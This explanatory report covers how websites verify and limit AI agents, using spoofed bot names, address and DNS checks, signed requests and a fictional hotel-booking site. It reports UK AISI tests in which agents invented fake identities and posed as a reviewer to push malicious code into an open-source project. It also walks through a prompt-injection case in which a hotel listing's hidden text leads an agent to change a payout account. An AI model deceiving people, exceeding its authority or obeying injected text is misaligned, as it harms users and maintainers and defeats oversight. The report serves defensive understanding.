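# AI agents without verifiable identity on the web: impersonation and privilege escalation

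## How websites tell visitors apart and decide what they may do

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task for someone, on websites or through other online tools. For example, a person who wants a hotel room in Porto below a certain price can have an agent open a booking site, read the listings, fill in the form and pay. The person is the agent's user, the company that runs the agent (such as OpenAI for ChatGPT's agent) is its operator, and the booking site is the service. The service's owner usually knows the least about the visit, and must use a series of short messages from a machine outside the service's control to decide who is visiting and what to allow.

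A website's decision about what a visitor may do can go wrong in two ways. A bot can pass itself off as a reputable company's agent, or an agent that a user sent to look something up may also be able to change or delete data. Both failures arise from the way web requests ordinarily work.

### What a web request contains

A browser or other program visits a website by sending requests, which the service answers. Each request contains the address of a page or function and a method, a single word for the kind of action. It also contains header fields, which are lines of labelled text. One of these is the User-Agent string, in which the program identifies itself. Another may hold a credential. After a person signs in, the service usually sends the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser returns with every later request. Programs that connect without a browser more often send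 an access token, which serves the same purpose. The connection also reveals the network (IP) address from which the request came.

Nothing backs up the User-Agent string. OpenAI publishes the strings that its crawlers send, and the one for its training crawler includes the words "GPTBot/1.3", which anyone can type into a program of their own. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to exchange requests, never gave the line a security role. Fielding (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, the core HTTP standard, also known as RFC 9110, lists its uses as tracing compatibility problems, working around the limitations of particular browsers and gathering statistics. The standard discourages programs from borrowing each other's names, but it treats a borrowed name as a request for pages made to suit the other program. (In the standard, "user agent" means any client program, browsers included.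 The phrase is much older than AI agents.)

The method matters more for what a visitor can do. GET requests a copy of whatever is at the address, POST sends data for the service to process, such as a completed form, and DELETE requests the removal of what is at the address. Fielding defines a method as "safe" if its meaning is "essentially read-only", so the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe by this definition, but POST and DELETE are not. The distinction exists to accommodate automation. Search crawlers follow every link they find, and browsers sometimes load pages before anyone clicks on the links to them. Neither practice would be tolerable if a GET could cancel an order.

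Whether a GET request is harmless depends on whoever built the site. Fielding gives the example of editing software that puts the action into the address, as in "page?do=delete". A crawler indexing the site will then delete pages. The standard requires the site's owner to disable such actions for safe methods such as GET, but no browser or crawler can check that the owner has done so.

The method can mislead in the other direction too, because many sites send ordinary search forms by POST. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the body that maintains the internet's technical standards, therefore marks POST as only potentially unsafe. It proposes a separate method, QUERY, for searches that need to carry more data than fits comfortably in an address. (QUERY has since become a standard, RFC 10008.) DELETE is rare. Few addresses accept it, and the delete button on a typical web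 page submits a form, which can only use GET or POST, so a filter that blocks only DELETE would leave most deletions open. The method is a decent first guess, but to find the state-changing requests, meaning those that create, alter or delete something, the owner of a service has to look at what the service's code does at each address.

### Who is this, and what may it do?

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. An HTTP service should refuse a request with code 401 if the credentials are missing or wrong, and with 403 if they are valid but do not entitle the visitor to the requested resource. The official label of code 401, "Unauthorized", is misleading because the code concerns authentication.

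A website can easily check who a visitor is but neglect to check what that visitor may do. Under HTTP's own sign-in scheme, as Fielding describes it, credentials that worked for one request count as valid for every other request in the same protected area. The service has to set its own rules for any finer limits, such as letting a session read invoices but not change bank details. An access token can carry a scope, which lists the actions it permits, but a session cookie usually has no such list, and whoever presents it can do whatever the account holder could.

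A website dealing with an AI agent also has two identities to establish. The cookie identifies the user's account but doesn't show whether the user or an agent is acting. The User-Agent string may name the agent's operator but isn't linked to the account. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, has encountered a version of this problem. Its *Verified bots* distinguishes "direct" bots, which only their operator can use, from "intermediary" services, which many different people can control. With an intermediary, a website may have strong reasons to trust the operator but none to trust the person giving the instructions. Under proper delegation, the user would grant the agent limited authority and the website could see both identities. If the user instead signs in and lets the agent continue in the same session, the agent has access to the whole account.

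### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

Not every AI bot needs an account. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds: crawlers that collect training data, fetchers that load a page when someone asks a chatbot a question, and agents that browse and interact with a site. OpenAI runs all three. GPTBot collects training data, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages to help answer people's questions. According to the paper, both are simple programs that download a page's raw text and cannot run the code that makes a modern site interactive. ChatGPT's agent works in a full browser, where it can fill in forms and, as HUMAN Security's *ChatGPT Agent* notes, act with the privileges of a signed-in user.

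Site owners have long used a file named robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, though the large companies' crawlers mostly comply. But OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person initiated the visit, and Google says its own user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file for the same reason. Those fetchers include Google's browsing agent, Google-Agent, according to PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity*. Site owners therefore cannot rely on robots.txt to keep agents away from a checkout page.

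The labels vary between companies, which can mislead anyone who configures a filter. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, July 2026) introduced Cloudflare's scheme, in which "Agent" covers both chatbots' page fetchers and agents that drive a browser, while checkout on a user's behalf has its own class, "Transact". A bot can belong to several classes at once. An owner who blocks "Agent" to prevent unwanted purchases will also block a chatbot that is only fetching the opening hours.

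Most bot traffic still consists of reading pages. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* (2026) includes a Cloudflare breakdown of crawling by purpose: 51.8 percent is for model training, 36.6 percent for mixed purposes, 8.6 percent for search and 3 percent for everything else. These shares are a poor guide to risk, since a single request to change a bank account can do more harm than a million page views.

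### The rule for good bots, and how it broke

Filters have traditionally admitted a "good bot" on three conditions, according to *The AI Identity Dilemma* (2025) by Radware, which sells protection against bots. The bot's User-Agent string had to carry a known name, its requests had to come from a network address that its operator had published, and it could send only GET requests. A name is easy to copy, so filters also checked the address. If an impostor passed both checks, the limit to GET kept the damage to copied pages and extra load on the server.

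Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, an older set of admission rules, describes a good bot in the same way. It required each bot to use a User-Agent string that no other verified bot used, make at most one request per second and avoid crawling sensitive paths. A bot that crawled a whole site also had to check robots.txt. These rules suited bots that read pages, but did not obviously cover bots that sign in and pay. Until July 2026, as Lee and Becker explain, Cloudflare allowed every verified bot by default.

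The rule that crawlers send only GET requests was always an approximation. According to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, Google's crawlers also send POST requests, and a few rarer methods make up under 1.5 percent of their requests, mostly because code on the page triggers them while the crawler renders it. A filter that allowed only GET would have broken some pages for Google. But these requests were side effects of reading pages, and a site owner could allow or block them without losing a customer.

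Agents that book and buy changed that. A booking is a state-changing request, so a properly built site will not accept it by GET, and a filter that restricts a shopping agent to GET stops it from completing a purchase. Radware argues that businesses are under commercial pressure to relax this restriction because they want to be present where customers now shop. So they permit POST for known AI agents. This removes the limit on damage for every visitor that the filter takes to be one of those agents. Protection then depends entirely on the identity checks, and the proof of identity that agent operators offer varies widely.

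Some of Radware's details are careless. Its text dates the launch of ChatGPT's agent to January 2025, while its own footnote gives July, and it cites Anthropic's documentation for a claim about OpenAI's advice to websites. However, better evidence supports its main argument. In *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page from late 2026, OpenAI encourages partner sites to admit its verified browser traffic to "sign-in and checkout flows". Fayolle and colleagues tested six agents against a range of bot defences and counted a visit to their test sites as a success only if the agent filled in a form and submitted it by POST. Some of the agents got past every defence.

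Cloudflare has since made a bot's permissions depend less directly on its identity. Under the rules that Lee and Becker announced, verification makes a bot eligible for admission, and the website owner's settings for its class of behaviour determine whether it gets in. This improves on a single list of good bots, but the rules still only control which kinds of visitor are admitted, so a visitor admitted to make purchases may be able to do much else on the site.

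### Four requests to a hotel-booking site

Take a fictional hotel-booking site. Small hotels list their rooms there, travellers book them, and the site collects the money and forwards it to each hotel's bank account, the payout account. Marta owns a guesthouse that she lists on the site, and she uses the same login to book rooms when she travels herself. Four of the requests that her browser can send are these:

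| Request | Method and address | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| View a room | GET /rooms/214 | Nothing |
| Book the room | POST /bookings | The room is taken and Marta's card pays for it |
| Change the payout account | POST /account/payout | The guesthouse's future income goes to another bank account |
| Delete the account | DELETE /account | Marta's listings and bookings disappear |

Under the old rule a bot could only view rooms. A useful agent must also be able to book them, but the site can't use the HTTP method to tell a booking from a more dangerous request. Booking a room and redirecting the guesthouse's income are both POST requests, sent with the same cookie from the same browser. The site can separate them only by address and by what its own code does there. Fielding also advises clients not to repeat a POST automatically after a lost connection unless they know that repeating it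 is harmless. An agent that tries a booking again may book two rooms.

Suppose first that a price-scraping firm with no account sends requests under the name of ChatGPT's agent, and the site admits them because of that name. The firm can copy every room and price, the site pays for the bandwidth, and the visitor statistics wrongly show the traffic as OpenAI's. The firm has a false identity but no excess permission. It can't access Marta's money because booking, payout and deletion all require her cookie.

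Now suppose that the agent is genuine. Marta signs in and asks ChatGPT's agent to find and book her a room in Porto. One hotel has hidden text in its room description that instructs AI agents to enter a new payout account. HUMAN Security lists ChatGPT's agent as susceptible to this kind of attack, called prompt injection. If the agent complies, every identity check correctly passes, because the request comes from a verified operator, in the right account, for something the account holder may do. The fault is that a session for booking one room could also change where the guesthouse's income is paid. Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy, because it has wide permissions and someone who lacks them has led it to use them on their behalf.

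An attacker can also exploit both faults together. Suppose the attacker's bot tries a long list of stolen usernames and passwords on the sign-in page, which is called credential stuffing. Normally the site would slow the bot down with puzzles that are hard for bots to solve. But the site exempts ChatGPT's agent from the puzzles so that customers' agents can sign in, and it recognises that agent by name alone, even though OpenAI signs the agent's requests so that sites can verify them. The attacker's bot therefore avoids the puzzles by using the agent's name. One of the passwords opens Marta's account, and the resulting session can do everything in the table, so the attacker changes the payout account and waits for the next transfer.

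Checking the signature would have kept the attacker from using the exemption, though the attacker could still have tried the passwords more slowly while posing as an ordinary browser. A confirmation sent to Marta's phone before any change of payout account would probably have protected her income from both the thief and her own misled agent, without the site needing to know which of them was making the request. It would not have affected the price scraper.

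## How a bot passes itself off as a known company's agent

The attacker on the hotel site got past the puzzles by typing in a name. Spoofing, or sending requests under someone else's name, often takes no more than that. If the site also checks where a request comes from, the impostor needs a plausible address too. Name and address checks can't catch some false claims, because the bot really is the agent it claims to be and the lie is about the person or company it works for.

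### A copied name

The simplest way to impersonate a company's bot is to copy the User-Agent string its operator publishes. GreyNoise, a security firm that monitors internet traffic through its own sensors, caught scanners doing this in the summer of 2026. Scanners are programs that try the same few addresses on many sites, looking for something left open. Their string for ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, was identical to the real one, so a rule that checks only the string could not distinguish the scanners from the crawler.

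The same scanners also made some careless forgeries. They opened 263,849 sessions under the name Google-Extended, a word site owners put in robots.txt to keep their pages out of AI training. No Google crawler identifies itself by that name, so all of these sessions were forged. The scanners also used two Amazon crawler names in strings that differ from the ones Amazon documents. A filter that compares the whole string with the official one would reject these, but one that only looks for a familiar word might let them through.

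### An address in the right network

ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages for people's ChatGPT questions, runs on servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Other customers rent servers there too, so a filter that checks only whether a request comes from the right cloud network can also let their bots through. According to HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025), all the genuine ChatGPT-User traffic on HUMAN's customers' sites came from one large Azure network, and so did nearly all the forged traffic.

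A filter that checks IP addresses can still allow too many of them. OpenAI lists ChatGPT-User's addresses in blocks of 16, two of which cover 40.84.221.208 to 40.84.221.239. A site owner who shortens the list by allowing every address that begins with 40.84.221 admits 256 addresses instead of those 32. One of the extra addresses is 40.84.221.0, from which HUMAN Security counted more than 14,000 requests.

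HUMAN Security treats these near misses as a deliberate tactic. That may be right, but all three of its example addresses end in zero, and an address also ends in zero after a logging system blanks out the last number for privacy. HUMAN Security doesn't mention any such blanking, but if it happened, some of these requests came from OpenAI's real addresses and the count of forgeries is too high.

Another campaign sent more than 7,000 requests a day to one customer's blog about AI, mostly under the names of Perplexity's, Mistral's and OpenAI's page fetchers. The requests came from over 10,000 addresses, all in the network of a single content delivery company (which serves websites' pages from machines around the world). Each address sent about ten requests on average, and 61 percent sent only one or two, so a limit on requests per address would hardly ever have taken effect. HUMAN Security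 infers that the sender used serverless functions, small programs that a cloud company runs on demand on whatever machine is free. The addresses weren't on the fetcher operators' published lists, so an exact comparison with those lists would have exposed the whole campaign.

### A real agent with an invented employer

An agent can also admit that it is an agent but lie about whom it represents. Suppose an agent from a well-known operator writes to Marta's guesthouse through the hotel site, says it is an AI agent booking for a large tour company, and asks for the trade rate. The site checks the agent's address or signature and finds it genuine. That check establishes only who runs the agent, not whether it represents the tour company. Marta or the site may see a "verified" label and wrongly assume that it covers the agent's claim about the tour company too.

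A genuine agent can also be used to register invented users. DataDome, which sells bot protection, describes someone using the AI browser Comet to create accounts at a financial services company. The accounts were apparently fake and meant for later abuse. The browser pressed the sign-up button every six to eight seconds for minutes on end, slowly enough to stay under a simple rate limit.

Attackers have also used real operators' systems instead of faking an identity. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* mentions cases in which attackers used ChatGPT's own infrastructure to insert database commands into a website's input, and Meta's crawler to look for security holes. A site that checked the operator would have identified it correctly and still let the attack through. These are individual cases reported by a vendor, so they show that this happens, but not how often.

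### Why the name is worth taking

An impostor could pose as an ordinary browser, and many do, so posing as an AI company's bot makes sense only if the site treats that bot better. DataDome lists the usual privileges: lighter scrutiny, a higher limit on requests in a given time, and exemption from the challenges given to suspicious visitors. Permission to submit forms, Radware's main concern, is another such privilege.

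Some real agents need permission to do more than read pages. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a sample of 281,627 agent visits that Cequence, another seller of bot defences, examined across five industries in mid-October 2026. In 85 percent of the visits, the agent only read or compared products. In the rest it did more, such as making a booking or signing in to an account. A site that wants this business and recognises agents by name also leaves its booking and sign-in forms open to impostors. Cequence has already seen attackers use the name of a popular consumer agent while trying stolen passwords on a marketplace's sign-in page.

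Impostors prefer to pose as page fetchers such as ChatGPT-User rather than training crawlers. HUMAN Security suggests two possible reasons, but says it can't be sure. Site owners often welcome fetchers because they hope to appear in a chatbot's answers, and irregular bursts of traffic look normal because a fetcher visits whenever somebody asks a question.

In HUMAN Security's data, impostors most often copied the name ChatGPT-User, although OpenAI publishes its IP addresses and any site could have checked them. The impostors seem to have picked the name that sites most wanted to admit and relied on sites not checking. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed*, an account of Radware's research, suggests instead that impostors will choose whichever agent has the weakest verification. This is plausible, but HUMAN Security's figures don't support it. Those figures also can't show how often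 impostors copy names that nobody could verify, because HUMAN Security studied bots whose operators document their networks.

### How much AI bot traffic is forged

HUMAN Security analyzed requests made to its customers' sites from 16 to 29 July 2025 under the names of 16 well-known AI crawlers and fetchers. The company counted a request as verified if it had the official User-Agent string and came from the operator's documented network addresses, and as spoofed if it had the string but came from other addresses. By this definition, 5.7 percent of the requests were spoofed, or more than two million a day.

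The report expresses most of its results as ratios of forged requests to verified ones, which are easy to misread. For ChatGPT-User the ratio was 1 to 5. For every forged request there were five genuine ones, so the forgery was one request out of six, or 16.7 percent. (It was not one out of five, which would be 20 percent.) The same conversion gives these shares:

| Name in the request | Verified requests for each forged one | Forged share of all requests under that name |
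|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 5 | 16.7% |
| MistralAI-User | 37 | 2.6% |
| Perplexity-User | 88 | 1.1% |
| DuckDuckGo's bots | 772 | 0.1% |

Nearly all the forged requests behind the overall figure of 5.7 percent used one name, ChatGPT-User. It accounted for about 1.99 million of the roughly two million forged requests a day under all 16 names. Forged and genuine requests under those names totaled roughly 36 million a day, of which about 12 million used ChatGPT-User. Of the remaining 24 million or so, probably well under 1 percent were forged.

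HUMAN Security's count of forged requests also depends on the published address lists being complete. If OpenAI had started using new servers before listing them, their requests would have been counted as forgeries, and DataDome complains that some operators leave their lists incomplete or out of date. But requests from genuine, unlisted servers should have risen and fallen with ChatGPT use, as genuine ChatGPT-User traffic did, between about 9 and 12 million requests a day. The traffic counted as forged stayed almost level at two million a day. That looks more like automated jobs running on a schedule, which is also how HUMAN Security interprets it.

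Most of the forged traffic came from bots copying pages. They requested the listing of one luxury home more than 54,000 times on a single site and 88,900 times across 19 sites. HUMAN Security suspects rival estate agencies were behind these requests. Bots also requested three of one company's earnings reports between 31,000 and 43,000 times each. They requested an article about oversized avocados more than 15,000 times, but the reason is unclear.

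All 16 forged names belonged to crawlers and fetchers, so the figures do not measure impersonation of agents that sign in and buy things. HUMAN Security says its findings do not extend to ChatGPT's agent, whose requests OpenAI signs. The figures also do not measure how many sites check those signatures.

### How many websites let a forgery in

DataDome sent forged requests to 698,214 websites, using a copy of ChatGPT-User's user-agent string, and recorded whether each site blocked the request, challenged it or let it through. In the results, which PPC Land dates to March 2026, 79.7 percent of the sites let the request through and 17.8 percent stopped it. DataDome concludes that almost four in five websites cannot distinguish real AI agents from impostors.

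The test doesn't support that conclusion. Public websites are meant to be open to strangers, and a site that admits every visitor without checking its identity has not mistaken the forgery for ChatGPT. A later DataDome test suggests that most sites do this. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3 percent of 21,491 sites let in all ten of the automated visitors that DataDome sent. The two tests covered different sets of sites, so subtracting 65.3 from 79.7 doesn't give the percentage of sites that were fooled. But many of the sites that admitted the false ChatGPT-User would presumably have admitted a bot under any name.

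The 17.8 percent figure is also ambiguous, because some site owners block ChatGPT-User altogether. Their sites would have blocked the forged request without detecting the forgery, just as they would block the real fetcher. To measure how much the name itself helps a bot get in, a researcher could send each site a second request from the same address under an unfamiliar name and count the sites that admitted only the request labeled ChatGPT-User. Measuring how many sites detect forgeries would also require knowing how they treat the real fetcher.

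The 79.7 percent figure covers only loading a page, which is a much smaller privilege than submitting a form. The test did not attempt to measure how many sites would exempt an impostor from puzzles at sign-in or accept a payment from it, although that number matters more to the owner of a service.

DataDome and HUMAN Security both sell protection against the problem they describe. HUMAN Security claims in its report that its product blocked 99.89 percent of the forged traffic, and DataDome's page ends by inviting readers to try its vulnerability scan. Their commercial interest is no reason to disbelieve their counts, which few others are in a position to make, but it is a reason to examine what they chose to count. HUMAN Security counted requests, so a busy site weighs far more than a quiet one, and all of its sites belong to companies that pay for bot protection. Such companies may attract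 more impostors than the average website does, or the protection may deter some. DataDome counted sites, so an abandoned blog weighs as much as a bank. The two percentages can't be combined into a rate for the whole web, and no other figure here provides one. They do show that impostors use these names on a large scale and that a copied name meets little resistance.

### Hunting for passwords under 32 names

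By the summer of 2026, impostors were using AI bots' names to request .env files as well as to copy pages. Many web applications keep their database passwords and cloud access keys in this settings file, and a badly configured server will send it to anyone who requests it.

Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* traced one actor that posed as 32 different AI bots while searching for exposed credentials. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the actor also looked for private keys and cloud configuration files, and that the names it used included those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers. Cequence says the search reached 48 percent of "affected" organisations. That percentage counts only organisations that had already been affected, so it does not measure the share of all websites, or of Cequence's customers, that the actor visited.

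GreyNoise's investigation of a similar group shows one way to tell that visitors with many names and addresses belong together. Programs differ slightly in how they put a request together, and these differences form a fingerprint that stays the same when the name and address change. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, GreyNoise saw requests under six AI crawler names, belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, that all had the same fingerprint. The requests under each name came from the same 824 addresses and in almost identical volume, which would be a strange coincidence if they came from the crawlers of four competing companies. A fingerprint identifies software but not its owner, and GreyNoise does not say who was behind the traffic.

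GreyNoise then compared the 824 addresses with the lists that the four companies publish, and none matched. The scanners also behaved differently from Anthropic's real crawler, which requested robots.txt more than any other file and never requested a file of credentials. Under the six forged names, the scanners never requested robots.txt. Blocking them by network would have been impractical because the 824 addresses lay in 795 separate blocks of 256.

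Over 90 days, the same fingerprint appeared with more than 1,500 User-Agent strings, most of them belonging to ordinary browsers. The scanner's owner may therefore have had no special interest in AI companies and may just have been trying every name that might work. PPC Land is right that the purpose sets this traffic apart from earlier cases, in which companies mostly wanted content that site owners had refused them. GreyNoise has no data on whether the AI names gave the scanner any access that the browser names did not.

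GreyNoise also doesn't know whether any server returned a file, since its sensors record only the requests. Decoys can partly fill that gap. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small group of servers on which two researchers planted .env files containing what looked like real cloud credentials. Any attempt to use a stolen credential raises an alarm. The researchers report that one credential hunter called itself GrokBot, after the chatbot Grok.

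In *AI Bot Cosplay*, the content delivery company Fastly counted more than six million requests that posed as AI crawlers while looking for .env files and other private data. Fastly, Cequence and GreyNoise may well have been watching some of the same scanners, so adding their numbers together or treating their reports as three separate outbreaks would be a mistake.

These scans also show a weakness in the old rule that a good bot only reads. Downloading a settings file changes nothing on the server, and a filter that limits AI bots to GET requests will allow it. But if the file contains a database password, that one read can let the impostor change or delete everything in the database.

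### False identities that models invented

In all of these cases, a person presumably chose the false name. In July 2026, AI models chose false names themselves during security tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave agents a hacking challenge and ran it 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

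In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The change needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, so the agent created fake online identities to win it. According to the programmer Simon Willison's summary of AISI's account, the agent used one of them to pose as someone who had reviewed the code.

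Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the project did not accept the code and that AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It also reports that Anthropic, in its own later assessment published in October, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic counted nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations. By subtraction, the other models did so in only one run out of 79.

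AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks, and it accepts that its choices partly enabled what happened. Given those conditions, Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising". An agent told to break into something is also a poor guide to how one told to book a hotel room will behave, so the rate of nine runs in 43 doesn't predict how often a customer's shopping agent will invent a colleague. But the tests do show that a current model can adopt a false identity to reach its goal without a person suggesting it.

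For a website, this is a harder version of the problem posed by the invented employer. The maintainer was dealing with user accounts, and checking which company operated the software behind them would not have revealed that the reviewer was made up. The agent ran into difficulty because the project required somebody's approval before any code went in, and its false identities failed to get it.

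## Verifying which company operates an agent

When a visitor claims to be a known company's agent, a service can check the claim in three ways. The weakest is to compare the visitor's network address with a list that the company publishes. A slightly stronger check looks up the name registered for that address and confirms that the name resolves to the same address. The strongest is to verify a cryptographic signature on the request. The first two identify the machine that sent the request, so they are only as reliable as the company's control over that machine. A signature depends on a secret key and works from any machine.

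### Why a false address fails

Checking an agent's IP address is useful only because an impostor normally can't complete a web visit from a forged one, although Radware names "IP spoofing" as one way to pass as an AI agent. A program can write any source address on the packets it sends, but it needs the server's reply to start a visit. Under TCP, the protocol that carries much of the web's traffic, the visitor's machine sends a short opening packet. The server answers with a number that is hard to guess, and it accepts no request until the visitor has acknowledged that number. The server sends this answer to the source address on the opening packet. If an impostor has written one of OpenAI's addresses there, the number goes to OpenAI's machine, so the impostor doesn't see it and can't continue. HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol, doesn't use TCP but normally requires a similar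 exchange.

An impostor could still break into a listed machine or reroute internet traffic, but both are far harder than typing a name. Radware also mentions residential proxies, which pass requests through home internet connections. These complete the exchange because the address is real, but the address belongs to a household and won't be on an AI company's list.

An impostor may be able to use a false address to fool a site that sits behind a content delivery company. Requests relayed by the company arrive from its own addresses, so it passes on each visitor's address in a header, often called X-Forwarded-For. Visitors can send this header too, so the site should trust it only on connections from the delivery company and read only the address that the company added. Otherwise an impostor can pass the address check by putting one of OpenAI's addresses in the header.

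### Published address lists

An address list takes very little work to use. The service downloads the operator's file, refreshes it regularly and checks whether the visitor's full address falls inside one of the listed blocks. It also has to use the file that matches the name the visitor gives, since an address that belongs to a company's training crawler doesn't support a claim to be its shopping agent. Google recommends this method for large volumes of traffic and publishes five files, sorted by the kind of visitor.

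Address lists go out of date, and Google's *Changelog* for its crawling documentation includes two changes from early 2026 that could have caused errors at a site that missed them. On 11 February, Google moved several of its address files and said that the old location would keep working "for the time being". Once it stops working, a script that falls back on its last good copy will keep using an increasingly outdated list without any visible error. On 20 March, Google introduced its browsing agent, Google-Agent, with a new address file. A site that checked only the earlier files could have treated genuine visits by that agent as forgeries.

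Even an up-to-date list can be misleading if several parties use the same addresses. One of Google's lists covers machines that fetch pages for other companies' sites on Google Cloud, for example when such a site retrieves a news feed for a user. Google owns the address, but another company's site prompted the request. TrustMyIP, a small site about network addresses, warns against using Google's general address list because it includes Google Cloud, where anyone can rent a server, as they can on Azure.

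Operators have trouble with shared addresses too. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of Web Bot Auth, notes that a company on rented servers can only republish addresses that belong to its cloud provider. Buying a dedicated block is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner.

### The two-way DNS lookup

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as googlebot.com into addresses, and it can also give the name registered for an address. Google's check uses both directions:

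1. Look up the name for the visitor's address. For 66.249.66.1 it is crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com.
2. Check that the name ends in a domain that Google uses for its crawlers.
3. Look up the address for that name.
4. Check that it matches the address the request came from.

The first lookup, from address to name, proves little by itself. Whoever controls a block of addresses chooses their names, so an impostor could give its machine a name under googlebot.com. But only Google can decide which addresses those names point to, so the second lookup, from name back to address, will not return the impostor's address.

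It is easy to stop after looking up the name attached to a visitor's IP address, but a forger can control that name. In *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, Willison (2025) describes a visit from something calling itself YandexBot, the crawler of a Russian search engine. He looked up its address, found a name under spider.yandex.com and took that as confirmation. The visitor probably was Yandex's crawler, but Willison had done only half of the check.

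The second step can also go wrong if a site follows Google's short instructions, which allow any name under googleusercontent.com, because Google also gives names in that domain to servers it rents out. Checking against the full name patterns that Google lists for each kind of visitor is safer. Those patterns require a visitor claiming to be Googlebot to have a name that ends in googlebot.com.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Verify The Bots Accessing Your Site* (2007) traces Google's instructions for the method to September 2006. Unlike a list, the method doesn't require the service to keep a file up to date. It does require two lookups for each new address, which can delay the response, so a busy service would store the results.

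Two-way lookups also work only if the operator has given its machines recognisable names. Radware recommends them especially for Claude and Grok, but Anthropic points site owners to a list of IP addresses instead.

### The parts of a signed request

Under Web Bot Auth, the operator creates a pair of keys, signs requests with the private key, and publishes the public key, which others can use to check signatures but not to produce them. The signing method comes from RFC 9421, a general standard for signing web requests that the IETF published in February 2024. Web Bot Auth adds rules about which parts of the request to sign and where to find the public key.

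In August 2025 Willison sent ChatGPT's agent to a test page that logged the headers of every request. The User-Agent string was that of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and didn't mention ChatGPT. The agent's identity was in three other headers, Signature-Agent, Signature-Input and Signature:

| Header | Part | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | | chatgpt.com | Where to find the public key |
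| Signature-Input | Covered parts | Host name, method, path, Signature-Agent | What the signature protects |
| | created | 20:53:58 UTC, 4 August 2025 | When the agent signed |
| | expires | One hour later | When the signature stops being valid |
| | keyid | A code beginning "otMqcjr1" | Which of the operator's keys to use |
| | nonce | A long random string | Makes each signature unique |
| | tag | web-bot-auth | Which set of rules applies |
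| Signature | | A string of 88 characters | The signature itself |

To sign a request, the agent's software writes out the covered parts as text, one per line. The last line lists the covered parts, along with the times, key identifier, nonce and tag. The software then computes the signature from this text and the private key. It doesn't send the text, because the service can rebuild it from the request.

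OpenAI publishes its public keys in a directory on chatgpt.com, at the path /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. Other operators that use this form of directory put it at the same path on their own domains. The key identifier is a fingerprint computed from the key, so an operator can replace a key and still be known to services by the same domain.

ChatGPT's agent signed more than Meunier and Major's current draft requires. The draft requires the signature to cover the host name (or the full address), the Signature-Agent header, the creation and expiry times, the key identifier and the tag. It recommends also covering the method and path, and makes the nonce optional. It advises that signatures last at most 24 hours.

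The draft doesn't require a signature to cover the body of a request, which usually holds a submitted form's contents. Most automated requests are GETs, and signing the body would force an agent to hold a whole upload in memory before sending it. To protect the body, an agent has to add a digest, a short fingerprint of the contents, and sign that.

### Checking the signature

A service that receives a signed request goes through these steps:

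1. Read the three headers and confirm the tag.
2. Confirm that the signature covers the host name and the Signature-Agent header, and that it has not expired.
3. Find the key with the stated identifier in the directory of the domain that Signature-Agent names. A stored copy of the directory will do while it is still fresh.
4. Rebuild the signed text from the request as it arrived, and check the signature against it with the public key.
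5. If the service keeps track of nonces, confirm that no earlier request used this one.
6. Find the domain in the service's own list of operators and apply the rules set for that operator.

The last step is essential because anyone can buy a domain, publish a key there and sign requests correctly.

Most site owners won't have to write this code. OpenAI says that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and Vercel all check its signatures automatically, and that their customers at most have to set a rule for the traffic. A service that checks signatures itself uses some computing time on each request and occasionally has to wait for a directory.

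Fetching a directory is also risky because a stranger chose its address. The address could point to a machine inside the service's own network, or return an enormous file. Meunier and Major recommend limiting file size and waiting time, and blocking private addresses. A service that deals with only a few operators can avoid most of the risk by fetching their directories in advance and ignoring all others.

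Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that services avoid the delay by responding at once, checking the signature afterwards and taking any failure into account when handling the caller's later requests. This is reasonable for a page view, but less so for a payment, which is harder to reverse.

### How a forged, copied or altered request fails

An impostor might visit the hotel-booking site with a Signature-Agent header that names chatgpt.com, but no signature. The header alone is no better evidence of identity than a User-Agent string, and a site that lifts its defences on seeing it is again trusting an unverified name. If the impostor adds a signature made with its own key, the third step fails because that key isn't in OpenAI's directory.

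A programming error can undo that protection. Some verifiers might keep every public key they have seen in one table and search it by key identifier alone. If the impostor has visited before under its own domain, its key is already in the table. The verifier will find the key, accept the signature and attribute the request to OpenAI. OpenAI has no way to notice, because the verifier never consults OpenAI's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require verifiers to look up each key together with the domain that published it.

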